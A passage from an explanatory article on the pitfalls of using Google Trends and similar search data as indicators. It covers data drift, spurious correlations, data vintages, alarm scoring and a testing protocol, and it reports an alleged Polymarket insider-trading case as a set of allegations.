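In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering over these bets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he looked up the results in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December, and made about $1.2 million. That would be a return of about 44% in seven weeks. The US commodities regulator also filed a civil complaint covering at least 23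 contracts on the same list, according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*.

These are allegations, and Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting *Wired*, reports that his lawyers do not outright deny that he used internal information. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling outside the reach of US law and that the information had no commercial value to Google. Google put him on leave and called the bets a serious breach of its policies. According to The Seattle Medium, Google also told CNN that the tool was available to all employees. Many people could therefore have known the answer.

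According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, people on Discord and X were speculating about a Google insider before the authorities acted.

Such inside knowledge does not change the search data and, if anything, makes the market price more accurate. Manipulating the searches would be worse for researchers, but there is no good evidence that anyone did so here. DeFi Rate's *A Google Insider?* mentions suspicious spikes in Google Trends but offers no proof, and the spikes could have come from traders looking up the candidates they had bet on.

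Music streaming provides a clearer case. In mid-2026, Spotify removed 500,000 fraudulent streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" after unusual betting on Kalshi, another prediction market. The song dropped from first to fourth in the chart. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) found no sign that Todd or his label was involved. A market on search rankings creates the same incentive, but the fraud would be harder for outsiders to detect because Google doesn't publish search counts.

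### Losing access to the data

Researchers can still examine a series affected by drift or manipulation, but they lost much of Twitter's data when the company ended free access in 2023. Research access costs about half a million dollars a year, which is beyond most academic budgets, and a detector like Toretter can't run without live access. The price also makes it harder for researchers to check each other's work. Jungherr and colleagues could challenge the German election study only because they had collected their own tweets.

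Chatbots create a similar gap, because there appears to be no public equivalent of Google Trends for the questions people ask them. OpenAI's comparison with Google is a single total, with no breakdown by subject, week or place. Shi and colleagues had to reconstruct conversations from page loads and guess at their context from the other websites people visited within 15 minutes. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Data Is Growing, But The Gaps Remain* that Google gives website owners more data on AI search than it used to, but still omits individual queries. As questions move from search engines to chatbots, researchers lose the old series without getting a new one to join to it.

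### Refits, reference terms and alarms

The most common remedy for drift is to refit the model on a rolling window of recent weeks, as ARGO does with 104. The choice of window is a compromise. Suppose the number of searches per case suddenly halves while illness stays constant, and the model uses the average ratio over the last $W$ weeks. After $k$ weeks, $k$ of the $W$ ratios are half the old value, so the estimate as a fraction of the truth is

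$$\frac{0.5}{1 - k/(2W)} \qquad (k \le W)$$

The table also gives the error that noise causes in the average ratio, if each week's ratio has independent noise of 20%.

| Window | Estimate after 13 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 67% of truth | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 52 weeks | 57% | 67% | 100% | 3% |
| 104 weeks | 53% | 57% | 67% | 2% |

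With one search term, a model fitted to only the latest 26 weeks recovers in half a year and has only a little extra noise. But 26 weeks don't cover a full year of seasons, and a model with 35 search terms would have more weights than weeks of data. Rafe and colleagues refit their models at every forecast date but keep all the earlier data, which reduces noise but also means the old relation always has some influence. All these methods also need official figures to refit to.

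Researchers can correct for drift without official figures by dividing the series for the term of interest by the series for a reference term that should be stable. This cancels out any change in total searches and any loss of searchers that affects both terms equally. The common searches that Google suggests for comparison, such as types of food, celebrities or the weather, are poor references for drift. Alby found that searches for the weather swung more than those for Germany's football league, perhaps because it had snowed, and people may be moving health questions to chatbots faster than questions about food. A condition that is about equally common every year, such as appendicitis, would probably be a better reference for flu searches.

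G-TAB, a tool that Rafe and colleagues describe, uses a bank of reference terms to put separate Google Trends downloads on a common scale. This addresses rounding and scaling, but it does not correct for changes in why or where people search. Dividing by a reference series also adds that series' noise. If both series have independent noise of 10%, their ratio has noise of about 14%, and a researcher would need twice as many draws to get back to 10%.

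A simple alarm can at least warn users that the relation has broken, by going off when the estimate has been too high, or too low, eight weeks in a row. If errors were as random as coin tosses, any given eight weeks would set it off 1 time in 128, and a year of weekly checks would produce a false alarm about one year in six. Requiring 12 weeks lowers the yearly chance to about 1%, but leaves users relying on a broken model for another month. False alarms would be more common in practice, because an error one week tends to continue into the next. Either version would probably still have caught the long run of overestimates by Google Flu Trends well before January 2013.

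Small changes are much harder to detect. To test their method, Rafe and colleagues added artificial signals of different strengths to their data. With 48 monthly forecasts for each of 20 terms, the method detected only the strongest. A relation that weakens by a few per cent a year could easily go unnoticed for several years in a record of that length.

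## How to test whether an indicator works

An indicator can stop working because of drift, or it may never have worked and looked good only because of how researchers tested it. Two series can match because both follow the seasons, or because someone tried thousands of search terms and kept the one that matched best. Most of these mistakes are fairly easy to fix.

### Series that share a season or a trend

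Many things peak once a year. If two series are smooth yearly waves with peaks $d$ weeks apart, their correlation is

$$r = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{52}\right)$$

Two series that follow yearly sine waves with peaks four weeks apart have a correlation of 0.89 over whole years. Searches about basketball can therefore correlate strongly with flu even if the two are unrelated. A shared upward trend has the same effect, because any two series that rise in a straight line have a correlation of 1.

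Subtracting the usual season and trend helps, but slow-moving series can still match by accident. If each month's value stays close to the last one, a series can remain above average for a year, and an unrelated series can easily do so in the same year. Prewhitening deals with this. The researcher first works out how the search series depends on its own past. In the simplest case,

$$x_t = \phi\, x_{t-1} + u_t$$

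where $x_t$ is the distance of searches from their average, $\phi$ is the share that carries over from one month to the next, and $u_t$ is the part that is new. The researcher then applies the same $\phi$ to the official series, $v_t = y_t - \phi\, y_{t-1}$, and correlates $u$ with $v$. This tests whether an unexpected rise in searches goes with an unexpected rise in the event.

Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017), in *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, used prewhitening to recheck a promising result from three American studies, which had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.70 between suicide-related searches and suicide or self-injury. Tran and colleagues objected that none of the three had corrected for shared patterns over time. This objection may not apply to all of them, since Moon and Barlev describe one as a comparison between states.

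Tran and colleagues collected search terms from earlier studies and from Google's suggestions. They found 29 series with enough data: 19 for the United States, five for Germany, three for Austria and two for Switzerland. They correlated each series with monthly suicide rates for several age and sex groups, from three months before the searches to three months after. Of the 1,043 correlations, 87 (8.3%) were statistically significant, compared with the 52 or so (5%) that chance alone would produce.

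They call these numbers roughly equal, which slightly overstates how close they are. If the tests were independent, 87 would be far more than chance would produce, but the tests overlap heavily. Suicides of older men are also counted in the total, and some series differ only in their quotation marks, so one coincidence can produce several significant results.

The directions of the correlations are stronger evidence against the indicator. More searches for "suicide prevention" were followed by more suicides among older men three months later, while more searches for "depression" were mostly associated with fewer suicides. The two largest correlations involved the same phrase and the same group, older American women. They were 0.56 when searches led suicides by three months and −0.51 when searches led by two, and it is hard to think of a mechanism that would reverse in a month.

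In a series of 84 months, any correlation above about 0.21 is significant, so the test would very likely have detected the 0.4 that Tran and colleagues expected from earlier work, but it could have missed a weak link. Prewhitening can also remove a real but slow effect, such as a long recession that gradually raises both searches and suicides.

### The best of many candidates

Prewhitening does not help a researcher who tries many words and keeps the one that fits best. For $n$ independent pairs of unrelated values, the quantity $\text{artanh}(r)$ roughly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The highest of 100 such values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The highest of 50 million, the number of queries from which Google built Flu Trends, is about 5.5 above. The best of 50 million unrelated series therefore has a correlation with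 the target of about

$$r_{\max} \approx \tanh\left(\frac{5.5}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Independent data points | Best of 100 series | Best of 50 million series |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 52 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 104 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Many of the 50 million queries are near-copies of each other, but this makes little difference. With 5 million independent candidates, the strongest correlation expected by chance falls only from 5.5 to 5.1 standard deviations above zero.

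Two years of weekly data contain 104 points, so a correlation of 0.9 might seem far too high for luck. But neighbouring weeks are not independent. If $\phi_x$ and $\phi_y$ are the correlations of each series with its own value a week earlier, the number of independent points is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\phi_x\phi_y}{1+\phi_x\phi_y}$$

If both series have a week-to-week correlation of 0.9, 104 weeks of data are equivalent to about 11 independent points, and the best match among 50 million unrelated series would reach a correlation of about 0.96 by chance. Flu changes even more slowly, with a week-to-week correlation of 0.96 in the ARGO data.

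A flu season is essentially one wave, and anyone who knows when it began, how high it peaked and how fast it fell can estimate the other weeks quite well. Three seasons contain only three waves, however many weeks they span. Switching from weekly to daily data gives seven times as many rows but adds no seasons. The 42-week out-of-sample test of Google Flu Trends was therefore weaker evidence than 42 independent observations would have been.

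The best way to avoid picking words that fit only by chance is to choose them for their meaning before looking at the outcome. A researcher who has to search through many words can run the same selection on words that cannot be relevant and see how well the best of those fits. A check of this kind found that searches for an arcade game predicted share prices better than searches for "debt". Only eight of 360 studies in the review by Hölzl and colleagues made any comparison with measures that should not match, such as random keywords.

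### Changing one thing at a time

An indicator should also be compared with a baseline that differs only in leaving out the search data. Rafe and colleagues built SignalAudit-QD to let outsiders check such comparisons forecast by forecast. They tested whether AI-patent publications help forecast a Google Trends index, which reverses the usual roles, but the same audit would work for testing whether searches help predict flu.

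One test compared two models fitted to the same months with the same settings, only one of which included patents. Storing both forecasts and both errors for each of 20 search terms in each of 48 months gave 960 matched pairs. Including patents made the forecast better in 421 pairs and worse in 431, and the other 108 were ties.

The average error was 3.150 index points without patents and 3.151 with them. To see how uncertain this difference was, Rafe and colleagues repeatedly resampled the results in three-month blocks, because errors in neighbouring months tend to be alike. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.036 to +0.039 points. They found no clear benefit from including patents, but their method misses weak signals, so a small benefit remains possible.

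Another of their comparisons shows how easily a weak baseline can mislead.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error, index points |
|---|---|
| Repeat last month's value | 2.953 |
| Model tuned for use with patents | 2.948 |
| Same model and tuning, patents removed | 2.943 |

The third row shows that the improvement over the simple baseline came from the tuning, and that the model did slightly better without patents. A researcher who saw only the first two rows could report that patents brought the improvement.

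Rafe and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the audit's checks. An earlier version of the check shifted the patent data by 24 months and filled the gap at the start with data from the end, which made patents seem to worsen the forecasts. When they dropped the months with no data instead, the effect disappeared. They could find the mistake because they had kept the code and the individual forecasts, and a published average error would not have revealed it.

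### Using data from the future

A retrospective test should give the model only the data a forecaster would have had on the forecast date. Smoothing the data with values from later weeks breaks this rule. Holding out random weeks is also risky, because the flu level in week 10 is usually close to the average of weeks 9 and 11, so a flexible model trained on both can estimate it with little help from the search data. Rafe and colleagues avoided using later data by recalculating averages and scales at each forecast date from earlier months only.

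Using revised official figures in a test lets in information that was not available at the time. The version of a figure that was available on a given date is called a data vintage. For example, hospitals might report 80% of a week's admissions one week later, 95% after two weeks and all of them after three.

| Admissions in | Published in week 2 | Published in week 3 | Published in week 4 | Final figure |
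|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | – | 96 | 114 | 120 |
| Week 3 | – | – | 128 | 160 |

A test that uses revised figures can credit a method with a forecast nobody could have made at the time. Suppose a forecaster in week 4 sees 100, 114 and 128 for the previous three weeks. Extending that rise of 14 a week gives 142 for week 4. The figures for weeks 2 and 3 are later revised to 120 and 160, so the same method gives 200 when tested on the final figures. If the true number for week 4 is 200, the test counts the forecast as perfect, although the forecaster would have predicted 142. Bracher and Funk found this error in Google's COVID-19 test.

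Researchers should make each forecast using the data as they stood on that date, and use the final figures only to score the forecasts. A statistical agency's archive may hold the old versions of official statistics. Search data also have different versions, but Google does not offer the old ones. Moon and Barlev describe a 2019 study that found large jumps at the start of 2011 in several search series, including "pregnancy". When Moon and Barlev repeated the queries, the jumps were gone, probably because Google had since changed its past data.

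SignalAudit-QD also has this weakness, because Rafe and colleagues downloaded both of their Google series in 2026 and used them to test forecasts for 2020 to 2023. They disclose this and mark every forecast accordingly. A fully realistic test requires data that were saved as they appeared.

### How many draws are enough

Medeiros and Pires found that an unlucky download can raise a nowcast's error by half. Researchers disagree about how many downloads a study needs. Hölzl and colleagues recommend downloading the same series on several days, for example 20 in a row, and averaging the results. If the downloads differ widely, they would seriously reconsider using the data at all. Moon and Barlev consider one download enough for most purposes if it contains no zeros. In their tests, the reliability of series without zeros averaged 0.95 and was never below 0.82, where 1 means that repeated downloads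 agree perfectly.

A reliability of 0.82 multiplies a correlation by $\sqrt{0.82}$, which reduces it by about 9%. That hardly matters to a psychologist looking for a large difference between countries, but it matters more for a nowcast, which depends on the latest value.

Search data from small countries require more caution. For the word "Selbstmord" (suicide) in Austria, Tran and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.74. In a single draw, searches had a correlation of 0.32 with suicides two months later. In the average of ten draws, that correlation was no longer significant, but searches had a correlation of −0.34 with suicides three months later. Researchers could have written a confident paper from either result.

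### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose 100 teams each test a different indicator, and ten of the indicators work. If a working indicator has an 80% chance of passing the test and a useless one has a 5% chance, then on average eight working indicators and 4.5 useless ones will pass. If only the indicators that pass are published, 36% of the published indicators are useless, even though every team tested its indicator honestly. That share rises further if teams try several search terms and report only the best one.

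The remedy is to commit to a forecast or an analysis plan in advance. Researchers can publish their forecasts before the outcome, as Stephens-Davidowitz did with turnout in 2012. For studies of the past, they can register their plan, although they can't prove that they hadn't already looked at the data. Moon and Barlev suggest registering the exact words, places and dates, along with rules for handling likely problems. For example, a team might plan to switch from daily to weekly data if the daily series contains zeros.

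Hölzl and colleagues measured how common such care is. They reviewed 360 social-science studies from 344 English-language papers, published up to December 2021.

| What the researchers did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason for their choice of words | 208 | 58% |
| Checked whether the words measured what they were meant to | 125 | 35% |
| Treated the difference between Google users and the population as a problem | 55 | 15% |
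| Downloaded more than one sample | 26 | 7% |
| All four | 4 | 1% |

The reviewers could not find basic details such as the region or time interval in 87 studies, so nobody could repeat their downloads. Peer-reviewed papers did no better than others. The share of studies that checked validity fell from 44% in 2014 to 33% in 2021, while checks on several samples became more common.

These counts show how many researchers reported a check, not how many results are wrong. Researchers also need less proof that searches measure public interest than that they measure racism or voting. About half of the studies of attitudes and behaviour included a validity check, compared with 22% of those on public interest. The review left out research on the spread of disease and on share returns, where checks may be more common because researchers can test against frequent official figures or prices.

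### Scoring alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% a day sounds low, but a health agency that monitors 50 regions makes 18,250 daily checks a year:

$$0.01 \times 50 \times 365 \approx 180$$

The number of false alarms per year is more useful than a percentage because it can be compared with the number of alarms staff have time to investigate. An indicator that raises a false alarm every other day, for example, would give staff about 180 a year to look into.

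A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more outbreaks. The table assumes that daily noise follows a bell curve and that an outbreak raises searches by three standard deviations.

| Threshold, standard deviations above normal | False alarms per year, 50 regions | Chance of catching the outbreak on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 180 | 75% |
| 3.09 | 18 | 46% |
| 3.87 | 1 | 19% |

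Real search data have more extreme days than a bell curve would produce, mostly because of news, so it is safer to set the threshold from several years of quiet days. Requiring two high days in a row would reduce the 180 false alarms to about two if days were independent, but the real number would be higher because a news story often lasts several days. The requirement would also delay each correct alarm by a day.

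Lead time is how much earlier an alarm arrives than a report from the next-best source. Suppose that searches cross the threshold on 6 March and doctors report the outbreak on 12 March. If the search data take two days to appear, as with the Google Trends API, the lead is four days, not six. The autumn rise in Legionella searches in Parma gave no lead because newspapers were already covering the outbreak. A long average lead also means little if it leaves out the events the system missed, so researchers should report lead time together with recall.

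Alarms should also be compared with a simple baseline. Rafe and colleagues tested an alarm meant to predict the months when interest in a term would be in its top quarter, judged by data up to 2019. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of high months that triggered the alarm and the share of other months that didn't. Their models scored 0.69, with or without patent data, while assuming that next month would be like this month scored 0.77.

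Rare events make all these figures uncertain. If a system catches four of five outbreaks, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 28% to 99%. A trial year with no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year.

### When the ground truth is poor

A poor ground truth can make a good indicator look bad. Suppose that a survey measures the true value with a typical error of 4 points, and that a search-based estimate differs from the survey by 5. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up, and the estimate's own error is

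$$\sqrt{5^2 - 4^2} = 3 \text{ points}$$

The search-based estimate can be more accurate than the survey used to judge it. However, their errors may not be independent. During a flu scare, worried people with mild colds search more and visit doctors more. Searches and official figures then rise together without a matching rise in flu, and the comparison makes the indicator look better than it is.

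A third measure can help. If searches ($x$), a survey ($y$) and hospital records ($z$) all measure the same thing with independent errors, the correlation between searches and the unseen truth is

$$\rho_x = \sqrt{\frac{r_{xy}\, r_{xz}}{r_{yz}}}$$

Suppose searches have a correlation of 0.6 with the survey and 0.5 with hospital records, and the survey and hospital records have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Then $\rho_x$ is about 0.71, higher than either observed correlation for searches. If news pushes up both searches and survey answers, the formula gives too high a value.

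Researchers can also test an indicator at a time when they already know what it should show. Hölzl and colleagues describe a study that tested whether searches measure anxiety in Japan by comparing them before and after an earthquake. Such a test can show that an indicator moves in the right direction, but not that it moves by the right amount. Researchers can also validate an indicator where records are good and then use it where records are poor, if people in both places search for the same reasons, though Moon and Barlev warn that they may not.

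Disagreement between searches and unreliable records is especially hard to interpret. Hölzl and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues suggesting that searches reflect rape and theft more accurately than police records or surveys do. This may be true, since victims often do not report these crimes. But a gap between searches and police records could equally come from people searching after a news story, and it is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

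### Avoid Google Trends or document its use?

In 2023, Alexandra Franzén argued that scientists "should refrain from using Google Trends". Hölzl and colleagues cite Franzén among researchers who found that repeated downloads can differ widely. Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025) reply in *Setting trends with google* that sampling noise can raise "unjustified doubts" about the data as a whole, and that researchers can reduce the noise by repeating queries. Moon and Barlev also think Google Trends is worth using carefully, with researchers reporting their exact queries and adding other evidence where possible.

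Averaging repeated samples of search data reduces noise, but the bigger problem is that stable data can still be useless. For "suicide" in the United States, Tran and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.99 between samples but found no significant link with suicide rates. The topic "Boredom" had earlier matched a survey of boredom with a correlation of 0.85, but on 5 June 2023 British searches for it rose by more than ten standard deviations because "ennui" was the answer to Wordle, a daily word puzzle. More samples would only have confirmed the spike. Moon and Barlev found the cause by looking at related searches.

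Springer and colleagues themselves report faults that neither averaging nor documentation can fix. Google offered two topics, "Organ donation" and "organ donation", with clearly different curves. Worldwide interest in one of them fell abruptly at the end of 2016, while searches for the term itself did not. Moon and Barlev found an unexplained dip in the topic "Psychological Stress" starting at about the same time. Readers can learn from careful notes which topic a researcher used, but not what Google changed.

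The case for avoiding Google Trends is therefore strong where there are no trustworthy figures to reveal such faults, as with many hidden attitudes. Hölzl and colleagues remain concerned about using searches to measure attitudes and behaviour, even if researchers follow all their advice. The case is much weaker for flu or car sales, where a forecaster learns within weeks whether the estimate was right and can stop using searches if they no longer help, even without knowing what Google changed. Documentation is necessary in both cases, but it is enough only when combined with regular tests against an outside measure.

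### A test protocol

A health department that wants to estimate flu from searches could proceed as follows. The same steps work for unemployment or sales.

1. State the mechanism. Write down who would search, when and why, and what else could make people type the same words. Also say which result would count against the idea, such as more searches for prevention being followed by more deaths.
2. Fix the words before comparing them with official figures, including quotation marks, plus signs, region and time interval. Search terms are usually safer than topics. Moon and Barlev found that the topic "Weather" apparently left out the Spanish words for weather and showed no interest in any Spanish-speaking country except Spain.
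3. Archive several draws, taken on different days, with the date and all settings. Save each version of the official figures too, since the agency may revise them.
4. Choose the baseline. Use the same model without searches, with the same training weeks and settings, and also the rule of repeating the latest official figure.
5. Predict forward. Record every estimate with a date before the official figure comes out. For flu, this should continue for several winters, because each one adds little more than one independent test.
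6. Score the estimates in the units that matter, such as cases or hospital beds, and give the difference from the baseline with an interval. For alarms, report recall, lead time and false alarms per year. List every word tried, including those that failed.
7. Set a rule for retiring the indicator before anyone depends on it. For example, the department could stop publishing the search-based estimate if its average error over a full season is larger than the baseline's, and bring it back only after a season of better results in private tests.

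In the 2011–12 season, Google Flu Trends had more than three times the error of a forecast that simply repeated last week's official figure. If Google had followed a rule of withdrawing any indicator that did worse than this simple forecast, it would have withdrawn the estimates before the winter when they rose to more than double the official figure.
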